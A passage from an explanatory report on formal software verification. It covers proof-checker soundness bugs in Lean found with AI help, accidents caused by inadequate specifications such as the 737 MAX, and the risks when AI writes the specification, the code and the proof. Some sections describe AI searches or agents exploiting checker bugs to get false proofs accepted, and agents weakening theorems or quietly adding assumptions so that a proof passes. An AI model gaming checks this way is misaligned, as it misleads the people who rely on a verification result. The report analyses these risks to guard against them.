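A proof that a processor follows its instruction set would not rule out either attack. An instruction set specifies what each instruction does to memory and registers, but not how long it takes. Both attacks leave memory and registers as the instruction set requires, and the attacker learns the secret from how long a read takes. In the Spectre example, the program also includes the check that C's rules require. The secret would therefore still leak even if engineers verified the application, compiler and processor end to end.

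System Knowledge's *seL4 verification*, a set of notes, classes both attacks as hardware bugs outside the scope of seL4's proof. They are outside its scope, but under the repair rule they are design failures for anyone who needs confidentiality, because the theorem has to cover timing before a proof can rule them out. This is consistent with Chlipala's argument, since he claims only that the middle specifications have no serious flaws in the respects that the main theorem covers. The same instruction set can therefore work as a lemma for a theorem about doses without helping to prove one about secrets.

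Some researchers are working on theorems that include time. MIT CSAIL's *High-Assurance Hardware* describes Kôika, a framework for designing processors in which proofs can count clock cycles, so engineers can prove that a design resists timing attacks. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes ways for seL4 to block timing channels between programs, and an effort to state formally what it would mean for them to work. But attackers can also measure the electrical and magnetic signals that a device gives off, as Chlipala mentions, and a proof about clock cycles does not cover those. A model can include a channel only after someone has thought of it.

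### Soundness bugs in Rocq and Lean

End-to-end proofs rely heavily on the proof checker, because trust in it replaces trust in the compiler, the processor and everything between them. A single soundness bug in the checker could undermine the guarantee for every layer. Rocq has had about one critical bug a year, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. In 2026 AI models made these bugs much easier to find. People using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven soundness bugs in Rocq, and more discoveries followed in Lean in the summer.

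Patrick Hulin found one of the Lean bugs with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.32.1 on July 22. According to Lean's release notes (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. Such a program already had cruder ways to get a false proof accepted. The bug did not affect people who used comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources, because it rechecks a proof in isolation from the program that produced it.

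The next bug was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

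The disproof was invalid. Kiran Gopinathan, who had earlier tested lean-zip, reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on July 28. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel dropped parts of certain complicated definitions without checking them. Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the error, but a program could bypass the interface and send the definition straight to the kernel. Lean's developers regard this as an implementation bug, not a flaw in the logic on which Lean is based.

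Nanoda checked the parts that Lean's kernel had skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. In one of those parts, the disproof used an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

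Isolated rechecking did not help either. Comparator separates the kernel from a malicious program, but this error was in the kernel's own rules, so the false proof could pass comparator too, according to Lean's notes on version 4.32.2. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design. A second checker adds less protection when it copies part of the first one's design.

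More fixes followed in August. Version 4.33.0 fixed another soundness bug that could get past comparator but not nanoda, and several that could not get past comparator. Version 4.33.1 fixed one that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then used that bug to build two different false proofs, and nanoda rejected both. Nanoda did accept a false proof based on another bug fixed in that release, though the developers believe lean4lean does not have this bug. The first fix for it missed a second copy of the same mistake elsewhere in the kernel.

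Some of the faults were in software the kernel depends on, just as the lean-zip error was in the runtime that lean-zip depends on. Older versions of GMP, a library for calculating with very large numbers, could give wrong answers in rare cases. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an overflow in Lean's runtime could corrupt memory and lead to a false proof. Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime or GMP were unaffected.

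Trusting the compiler as well as the kernel adds another possible source of error. Security researchers at Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find a text-handling function that gave one answer in Lean's logic and a different one in compiled code. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The error was not in the kernel. Lean lets users accept the results of compiled code as part of a proof, but it records this as an extra axiom, which anyone could have seen by listing the theorem's axioms in Lean.

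### Accidental errors and deliberate search

Most programmers would never trigger these bugs by accident. Triggering the one behind the Collatz disproof required a program that bypassed Lean's normal interface. Monniaux and Boulmé played down the danger that Rocq's bugs pose to CompCert for much the same reason. Even a checker with a few bugs is very good protection for people who write a proof because they think their program is correct.

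Suppose a theorem is false and a search for a proof keeps going until the checker accepts something. A sound checker would reject every attempt, so the search can succeed only by finding a bug in the checker. This is true whether or not the person or AI system doing the search intends to cheat, and a better search is more likely to find such a bug.

A proof checker's approval is weaker evidence when a determined search could exploit its bugs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a theorem is equally likely to be true or false, and that if it is true, someone will find a proof 90 percent of the time. If it is false, an honest attempt at a proof might trigger a bug and be accepted one time in a thousand. The checker's approval then makes the theorem 99.9 percent likely to be true. But if a determined search could get a false theorem accepted 30 percent of the time, approval makes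 it only 75 percent likely (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3)).

Independent checkers also protect better against accidental errors than against someone searching for a false proof that they will accept. If two checkers each wrongly accept one false proof in a thousand, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million. But someone who knows of a bug in each can build a false proof that exploits both bugs, as the Collatz disproof did. Lean's developers still consider a second checker worthwhile, because it forces an attacker to find two bugs that work together. They advise anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to keep both checkers up to date. Every false proof described here that exploited Lean's kernel would apparently have failed the check in a current version of nanoda or lean4lean.

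Keeping the kernel small helps protect against both accidents and searches for bugs, because a small program has less code that could contain a bug and more people can read all of it. Lean's kernel is small compared with the rest of Lean, but several of the bugs were in its complicated rules for inductive types, which define things like lists in terms of smaller things of the same kind. In August the developers added a second check on some of the definitions that the kernel generates for these types, so that a single mistake is less likely to make it accept an invalid proof. They could also verify a checker, and Lööw and colleagues ran a verified proof checker on Silver. But another proof checker had to approve the proof that it was correct, so verifying a checker reduces the need for trust without removing it.

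Lean's developers repaired the bugs quickly. They had a fix for the Collatz bug an hour after Gopinathan reported it and released a new version the same day. The memory error behind the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took about three hours to fix, and the remaining mismatch between the logic and the compiled code took five days. After a repair, anyone can automatically recheck old proofs with the new version. But these repair times start when someone reports a bug, and someone who wanted to pass off a faulty program as verified would have no reason to report it.

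## How often do accidents happen when software does what its specification says?

Accidents in which software followed an inadequate specification are common. One review of past incidents attributed 44 percent of them mainly to an inadequate specification. Another attributed a roughly comparable 40 percent to missing code, and 18 percent to ordinary programming mistakes. This record is longer and broader than the one for verified software, but less exact. Few of these systems had a mathematical specification, so reviewers had to judge afterwards what each one should have required.

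### Industrial control systems

A 1995 review by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), covered 34 incidents involving control systems. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats its analysis unchanged. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* lists the primary causes: inadequate specification (44 percent, or only 15 incidents), changes after the system entered service (20 percent), design and implementation (15 percent), operation and maintenance (15 percent), and installation and commissioning (6 percent).

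O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from a book of industrial accidents, describes a typical specification failure. A factory relied on its water supply for firefighting, and an alarm sounded if the pressure fell. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up, so the alarm stayed silent. The alarm worked as specified, but it monitored pressure when its designers wanted to know whether water was available.

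HSE's figures don't measure how common such failures are among all control systems. HSE published the cases to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, so it had little reason to include cases with obscure defects. Its categories also don't match design risk and implementation risk. For example, a change made after a system enters service could involve either risk, because it can violate a good specification or follow a bad one.

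Maintenance changes are a major source of software faults in medical devices. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites a study of 3,140 device recalls by the US Food and Drug Administration. Faulty software caused 242 of them, and in 192 of those cases programmers had introduced the defect while maintaining the software. Rerunning a proof after every change would catch the defects that violated the specification.

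### Errors found in testing

In 1993 Robyn Lutz published a study of software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. According to *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of Lutz's paper, 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the development process that made the mistake likely.

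The study is known for tracing safety-related errors to requirements, but these errors include both implementation failures and design failures. The largest group of faults, 52 percent on Voyager and 47 percent on Galileo, were functions that were present but did not follow the functional requirements. Taken literally, these are implementation failures, because trying to prove that the software met those requirements would have exposed them. They occurred mainly because people did not recognise or understand the requirements. Nearly half of the safety-related errors with that cause involved missing requirements, which are design failures.

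The faults in how the software interacted with other parts of the spacecraft came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams instead, often between programmers and the systems engineers who knew how the hardware behaved. The programmers had false assumptions about the systems around the software.

Later evidence from NASA is similar and has the same ambiguity. NASA (2013) describes a review that identified 130 root causes and traced most of them to an inadequate understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, not to coding errors. Better requirements work at the start of a project can prevent only some of these problems. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, report that engineers on complicated systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after the system is in use.

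### Fifty-five incidents since 1962

Prokop's newer count, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, about 90 percent of them in aerospace. Two NASA teams spent two years collecting every case they could document. They judged whether extra code could have prevented each incident, and whether its cause was a traditional programming error, such as a typing mistake or a conflict between tasks running at the same time.

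Extra code could have prevented 22 of the incidents, and 10 were programming errors, with one incident in both groups. The remaining 24 included wrong data, wrong commands from operators and other faulty logic. None of the incidents came from a compiler, operating system, programming language or development tool, although verification tools did cause some of the bugs in verified software.

Missing code is only a rough guide to missing requirements. In 2007, computers on F-22 fighters crashed when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. Prokop doubts that anyone would have written a requirement about the date line in advance, and suggests a realistic test might have been a better way to find the problem.

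The 18 percent figure for programming errors probably understates the share of implementation failures. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because ground software produced figures in pound-force seconds, while its written specification required newton-seconds. Each figure was too small by a factor of about 4.45. Prokop classifies this as a data error, but it is an implementation failure, because a proof that the software met its specification would have failed.

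Prokop's figures also change when weighted by deaths. Seven of the 55 incidents killed people, and the table lists 403 deaths. Programming errors caused three of the seven fatal incidents, a higher share than in the whole collection, but only 33 of the deaths. Missing code accounts for 351 deaths, 346 of them in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

### Three classifications of one explosion

Reviewers can agree on what happened in an accident and still disagree about the type of failure. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996. Easterbrook (2005) explains that its navigation software came from Ariane 4, where analysis had shown that a certain number could never grow too large for its space in memory, so the programmers left out protection against this overflow to reduce the load on the processor. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and the number overflowed.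 The main navigation unit and its backup ran the same software, so both shut down. The rocket's main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

Prokop classifies the Ariane 5 failure as a programming error. In *Spec bugs*, Hollander (2025) counts it as a specification error because the requirements failed to capture what people wanted. It is a false assumption under the approach used for the infusion pump's sensor, because a proof that the number would fit was sound for Ariane 4 but relied on a flight path that Ariane 5 did not follow. Hollander founded a company that sells testing tools for autonomous vehicles, so he has a commercial interest in errors that proofs miss.

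Another of Hollander's examples is easier to classify because the software did what its programmers intended. A military targeting device reset its coordinates when someone changed its battery, and soldiers using it called a fatal air strike on themselves.

### Lufthansa Flight 2904

On September 14, 1993, an Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain in Warsaw, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. After landing, an airliner slows down with its wheel brakes, with thrust reversers that redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and with ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Reversers or spoilers that open fully in flight can cause a crash, so the software first checked for signs that the aircraft had landed:

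- The reversers could open only if each main landing-gear leg carried at least 6.3 tonnes.
- The spoilers could open if each leg carried that load, or if the wheels were turning at a speed equivalent to at least 72 knots.

The crew expected wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so they approached fast and banked slightly. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels touched down nine seconds later, at about 1,525 metres. Until then, the left landing gear carried no load, and the right wheels slid over the water without turning fast enough. The spoilers and reversers began to open only when the left wheels touched down, and the wheel brakes began working about four seconds after that.

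The software followed its rule, which was good at keeping the reversers from opening in the air but did not guarantee that they would open in time after landing. For that, the designers relied on the usually correct assumption that a landed aircraft soon has weight on both legs or fast-turning wheels.

Loosening the rule is also dangerous. In 1991, a thrust reverser opened during the climb of a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and all 223 people on board died. An adequate specification for the A320 has to address both hazards, and engineers cannot use a proof to decide how to balance them.

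The Polish investigators attributed the Warsaw accident to the crew's decisions after the wind-shear warning, and added that the aircraft's design had limited the use of its brakes. A survey that recorded only the main official cause would count this as pilot error. The accident is also missing from Prokop's collection, which does include a similar crash landing of a Tupolev Tu-204 in 2012.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

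The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. They tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the tailplane to bring the nose down. In simplified form, its original rule was:

if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the angle-of-attack sensor reads too high, move the tailplane by up to 2.5 degrees to lower the nose

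Pilots could counteract and stop MCAS with the trim switches on their control columns, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On October 29, 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high because of a faulty calibration. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than twenty times before they lost control. All 189 people on board died. On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed shortly after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off. MCAS again pushed the nose down, and 157 people died.

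In both crashes, MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do. The design was inadequate because one false reading could trigger MCAS repeatedly, and the repeated movements could together overpower the pilots. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within seconds. In its safety assessment, it had not considered how they would cope with the other alarms the same faulty sensor would set off.

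Boeing fixed MCAS by changing its specification. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot move the tailplane further than pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column. Proving that the software behaves this way would require a different theorem from proving that it met the old specification, so the original failure was in the design.

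The old rule would have been safe on both flights if the sensors had worked, but they sit outside the aircraft, where birds and ground equipment can damage them, so Boeing should not have assumed that a single reading was always correct. Prokop counts the crashes among incidents that a project could not reasonably have foreseen. This is hard to accept, because a Boeing engineer had asked in a 2015 email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

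The 737 MAX also had an implementation failure. Boeing intended every plane to warn its pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the delivered software gave the warning only if the airline had bought an optional display. Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. The National Research Council observes that accidents usually have several causes and that software is rarely the only one, so a table that lists one cause for each accident omits the others.

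### Does safety belong to the whole system?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and surroundings, and that nobody can establish it for software alone. *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017) summarises her as arguing that in almost all software-related aerospace accidents, the software behaved as designed, but the design was unsafe for the whole system. Engineers who make one component have little control over how it interacts with the others.

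Course notes from MIT (2004) describe an accident at a chemical plant in which no component failed. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water. Its designers had programmed it to leave everything as it was and sound an alarm if something went wrong. The computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It kept the water flow low while the operators investigated the gearbox, and the reactor overheated.

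Leveson therefore separates safety from reliability. A more reliable computer would only have held the water at the wrong setting more consistently. In the method she developed, analysts start with the accidents they want to prevent and work out which actions by software or operators could lead to them. They consider actions that come too late, as in Warsaw, as well as actions that should never happen.

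Supporters of verification can accept this argument and still defend proofs. Leveson's method produces constraints on the software, such as a limit on how far MCAS may move the tailplane, and someone still has to show that the code obeys them. Engineers can also use the specifications of a system's parts to try to prove that the whole is safe, as McCarthy proposed for airport landings. For the chemical plant, that proof would fail at the rule that held the flow of cooling water constant, if the model of the plant included the heat from the reaction. This seems a good reply where people understand a system's surroundings well enough to model them, but Leveson's objection still applies where they don't.

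The accident record also includes only the mistakes that earlier checks missed. Aircraft makers review and test flight software under demanding standards, and the testers of Voyager and Galileo found many functions that did not meet their requirements. If engineers checked their code less carefully, implementation failures would probably cause a larger share of accidents. "Almost all" seems too strong for the spacecraft losses that Leveson studied. They include the Mars Climate Orbiter and a Titan rocket that put its satellite into the wrong orbit in 1999 because someone entered −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476.

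Most of the software in these studies had no formal proof, so the studies don't directly measure how many accidents proofs would have prevented. A proof against the written specification would have caught the Mars Climate Orbiter's wrong units, but the Warsaw and MCAS rules would have passed. Attempting a proof might still have helped with MCAS, because an engineer would have had to write down the assumption that a single sensor was always right.

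## What can go wrong when AI writes the specification, the code and the proof?

When an AI system writes the specification, the code and the proof, it can produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. This used to be rare because proofs took too much work for most software. Language models greatly reduced that work in 2025 and 2026, and people who can't read a formal specification can now request a verified program.

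### Proofs become cheap

In 2025, language models were worse at writing proofs than at writing code or specifications. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 189 small programming tasks in Lean. The best general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6 percent of the tasks and correct specifications for 52.3 percent, but succeeded at only 4.9 percent of the proofs when given one attempt at each. A model trained specifically for proofs succeeded at 11.2 percent. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by an engineer at the verification company Galois, reports that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert to guide the whole project.

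By September 2026, a team of AI agents had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks, according to Anthropic. Trail of Bits says the proof is 13 million lines long. Verifying software also became cheaper. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that Chuyue Sun and colleagues used an AI tool to verify the messaging app Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500. A similar job had taken three specialists five months.

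### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

One project avoided most of the difficulty of writing specifications by starting from existing tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software.

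A fuzz test is a short program that takes a string of bytes, passes it to part of a library and sometimes checks the result. Claude turned tests of this kind into theorems about every input at once. In outline, each theorem reads:

for every input d smaller than 64 megabytes, test(d) exits normally

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit means no crash, no memory error and no failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). Claude proved theorems for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls into a library. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines and the whole collection about 180 million, according to the Ukrainian news report *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* from РБК-Україна. Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody had to read them.

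The work exposed bugs that had survived years of testing. One, in an image decoder, appears only when the input is nearly 64 megabytes long and the program uses more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers seldom try inputs that large because each one takes so long to run. РБК-Україна also lists these:

- A counter could fall below zero during decompression and make the program write outside its memory.
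- A program could read outside its memory if it carried out operations on files in a particular order.
- The widely used XML parser libexpat had a vulnerability.
- A logic error let users get round a restriction on loading files.

Claude also repaired bugs and proved the theorems again for the corrected code.

Fuzz tests make good specifications partly because people wrote them and, in doing so, decided which functions needed to withstand hostile input and which results counted as failures. Nearly every program also needs to avoid crashing, so there is little to misunderstand about that requirement. But it is weak, because an image decoder that turned every photograph into a black rectangle would still meet the specification unless the fuzz test also checked the picture.

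Anthropic states several other limits. The theorems cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, with all their libraries built in. The programs run on RISC-V processors in a mathematical model of Linux. Most laptops and phones have other processors, so their owners run a different compiled version of each library and still have to trust the compiler that produced it. The theorems also don't cover a browser that calls a library from several threads, or calls its functions in an order that no fuzz test uses.

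In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) approves of proving theorems about compiled code, because then nobody has to trust the compiler or a formal description of the programming language. The trusted computing base still includes the models of the processor and Linux, and both need validation. Keles wants people to say which properties of which program they have verified, instead of calling software "formally verified". This would help because someone who hears that an image decoder is verified will probably assume that it decodes images correctly.

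### Verified programs with nothing to verify

When no existing test supplies the theorem, a model has to write the theorem itself and may leave it out altogether. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show how often this happened in one system. They rebuilt a method published by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula in 2025, in which a model writes a program in the verification language Dafny, Dafny's verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 as the model and made ten attempts at each problem.

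Dafny programmers state what must be true of a function's result in an "ensures" clause. If there is no such clause, the verifier still checks that the function finishes and never reads past the end of a list, but it proves nothing about whether the answer is right. Vempaty and colleagues therefore separate three checks:

- Acceptance: the verifier accepts the program.
- Binding: at least one ensures clause mentions a condition or function defined in the specification.
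- Fidelity: the specification accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.

Their example is a function that should return the largest number in a list. A good specification would define a condition along these lines:

MaxCorrect(nums, r): r occurs in nums, and no number in nums is larger than r

If the specification contains this condition but the function has no `ensures` clause, nothing connects the function to `MaxCorrect`. The verifier then accepts the function whatever number it returns, but the binding check rejects it.

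Now suppose that the function's contract does include MaxCorrect, but the model has defined MaxCorrect to require only that r is at least 0. A function that always returns 0 passes both the verifier and the binding check, even though it returns 0 instead of 7 for the list [5, 3, 7]. To catch this, someone has to test whether a wrong answer satisfies the specification.

The results for the rebuilt method cover three collections of programming problems:

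| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Attempts that the verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any ensures clause | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs that passed the binding check | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, the verifier accepted 1,625 programs, but only about 31 had a proof tied to the specification, so its approval was not evidence that a program was correct. Most of the programs were still correct, since 92.6 percent of all attempts passed the basic tests.

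Vempaty and colleagues blame how people summarise such results, not the method they rebuilt. Li and colleagues' instructions to the model included an example function with no ensures clause, followed by expected results. Dafny assumes those results during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The model produced programs with the same structure, but the experiment did not isolate the example's effect.

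They also warn that a specification can fail the binding check without being empty. For a function that doubles a number, "the result equals 2 × x" is a good requirement, but the check rejects it because it mentions nothing defined elsewhere. Conversely, a condition that is always true would pass. The fairer figure for HumanEval is therefore the 94.7 percent of accepted programs that had no ensures clause at all, and so no theorem about the answer.

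VCG, a system from Vempaty and colleagues, divides the work among seven AI agents. Before its launch, they found that about 27 percent of the components Dafny had accepted failed the binding check, so they made the check compulsory. They then tried VCG on two collections of Rust problems. In the first, 124 of the 1,080 answers that had a proof for every component still failed hidden tests (11.48 percent). In the second, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82 percent).

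The cause could be a wrong specification, the translation into Rust or the tests themselves. The study doesn't separate these, so its figures mix design failures with implementation failures. Better evidence about the specifications comes from the second collection, where 1,316 verified answers passed the hidden tests but only 535 of them (40.7 percent) also passed a set of checks that includes testing the specification on right and wrong answers. So many of the correct programs apparently came with a faulty specification. Such a program works today, but a later version could give wrong answers and still pass its proof, as the factoring program that returned 1 and 14 did.

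### How well do models write specifications?

Models have become better at writing specifications since VERINA, but on a harder test in May 2026 even the best model failed on more than a fifth of the tasks. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write specifications in Verus, a verifier for Rust, for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8 percent, other leading models on 51.1 to 57.8 percent, and models with downloadable weights on 21.5 to 25.5 percent. Agents often failed to specify problems that they could solve in ordinary code.

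A simple problem illustrates the mistakes. The input is a sorted list and a number k, and the program must return the first position of k, counting from 0, or −1 if k is absent. Agarwal and colleagues give four faulty specifications:

- One requires every number in the list to be larger than the one before, which excludes [10, 20, 20, 20, 30].
- One forgets to require a sorted list, so it allows [3, 2, 3] as an input.
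- One never accepts −1, even when k is absent.
- One accepts any position that holds k, so for k = 20 in the list above it accepts 3, although the first 20 is at position 1.

These mistakes are more dangerous when the specification assumes too much about the input or requires too little of the output, because a faulty program can then pass verification. A program that mishandles repeated numbers can pass under the specification that excludes them, and a program that returns position 3 can pass under the one that accepts any position. If a specification instead allows unsorted lists or forbids −1, a correct program fails verification, and somebody will probably investigate.

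An Anthropic experiment suggests that AI finds bugs more reliably when it knows what the program should do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs in four open-source projects, including the database SQLite. Each bug violated a rule about how the program should behave. Claude Mythos 5 received the faulty source code and had to produce an input that triggered the bug. When it had to work out the rule itself, it found 11 bugs by reviewing the code and 8 by attempting an informal proof of correctness. When the researchers supplied the rule, it found 20 by review and all 21 by informal proof.

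Working out the rules is somewhat easier than the gap suggests, because telling a model exactly which rule a program breaks also hints at where to look. Models are also improving quickly at this. With only the source code to review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models had memorized many of the older bugs in training, but of the nine bugs that no model had memorized, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

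### A valid proof of a misstated problem

Mathematics offers a clear example of how a mistranslation can make a false statement provable. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, take it from FaithformBench, a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave one system, Kimina, a deliberate error: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina translated the statement as:

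for every natural number x, if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51

No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, because 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9. The theorem is therefore vacuously true, like a guarantee whose assumptions nobody can meet, and a proof checker will accept a proof of it. Every specially trained translation system in the study made silent changes of this kind, and the systems that were best at translating correct statements made them most often. Tolmach and Klaus cite another study in which 89.5 percent of an agent's Lean versions of graduate-level statements compiled, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the originals.

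The same kind of slip could make a famously hard theorem easy to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. If a translator added the assumption that c is no larger than a, the proof would take one line, since a^n + b^n > a^n ≥ c^n. Readers would probably notice the extra assumption in a statement this short, but they could easily miss it in one that relied on dozens of definitions.

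For the 2026 proof of Fermat's theorem, Anthropic used a comparison tool to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude's help. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof has roughly 17 million lines of Lean, and that the organisation that develops Lean ran it through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that experts still had to confirm that the code stated the hypothesis correctly and hid no extra assumptions. This is much less work than reading the proof, because they need to check only the statement and the definitions it uses.

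Software developers rarely have an agreed specification to compare the AI's version with. A company that wants a verified payroll program has none, whereas mathematicians had agreed on what Fermat's theorem means long before any AI system tried to prove it.

The mathematical model also has to match the program. Tolmach and Klaus describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude to specify the version of Raft in etcd, a widely used database. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across the leading AI models in that study, specifications scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax and about 46 percent for agreement with the real program.

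### Is specification the new bottleneck?

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that once AI had automated proofs, the challenge would move to defining the specification correctly. He was optimistic because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof, and he thought the risk of AI losing some subtleties when translating between English and formal language was manageable. In September 2026, Tolmach and Klaus wrote that the bottleneck had already moved to specifications and models. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells expertise in both, but the examples they cite are easy to check.

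Hillel Wayne (2026), in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, is more pessimistic. Wayne advises companies on TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and complains that specifications written by beginners with AI often check nothing. One example comes from a security project that shares data about threats. It defines when a computer may import some data:

import is allowed if the policy permits unsigned data, or the data is signed

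The specification then includes an automated check that import is not allowed when the policy forbids unsigned data and the data is unsigned. This follows from the definition, so the check would succeed however the real software behaved. Nobody had run the check, because the file lacks a line it needs in order to load.

In Wayne's experience, models write obvious properties and miss subtle ones, such as those that fail only when two events happen in an unlucky order. Wayne and a client could not get Claude to write a good liveness property, which requires that something eventually happens and would rule out the pump that never starts. Cheng Huang, an expert, did get a model to write a more demanding property, that a read never returns older data than the system had already committed. But Wayne worries that AI won't bring formal methods to ordinary programmers if only experts can use it well.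 These are one consultant's impressions from March 2026, and Wayne suggested they might be out of date by June.

Specification seems to be the bottleneck for most software, but not all. In VERINA, models failed at proofs far more often than at specifications, so proof was still the bottleneck in 2025. Anthropic's 180 million lines suggest that this has changed, although they concern a different kind of theorem. A property such as not crashing was already easy to specify, and most of the remaining doubt is about the models of Linux and the processor. For a payroll program or a reactor controller, someone has to decide what the software should do, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't help with that decision.

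If one AI model writes both the specification and the code and misreads the request, both will probably contain the same mistake, and the proof will still succeed. Separate people writing the two would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

Tolmach and Klaus add that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the theorem. Suppose an agent can't prove that its sorting function returns a permutation of the input, because the function drops repeated numbers. It can repair the function or delete the permutation condition, and the verifier will accept either. A simple precaution is to settle the specification before the agent starts the proof and require a person to approve any later change.

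If AI writes the specification, people could also lose the understanding they would have gained from writing it. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, began modelling a rule about account balances in Rocq before anyone had implemented it. Within a few weeks, trying to prove that accounts could always pay their fees had exposed a bug in the design. An AI system can make such discoveries too. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a model to formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. The benefit depends on the agent reporting what went wrong in the proof instead of quietly adding an assumption that makes it work.

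### Checking the specification

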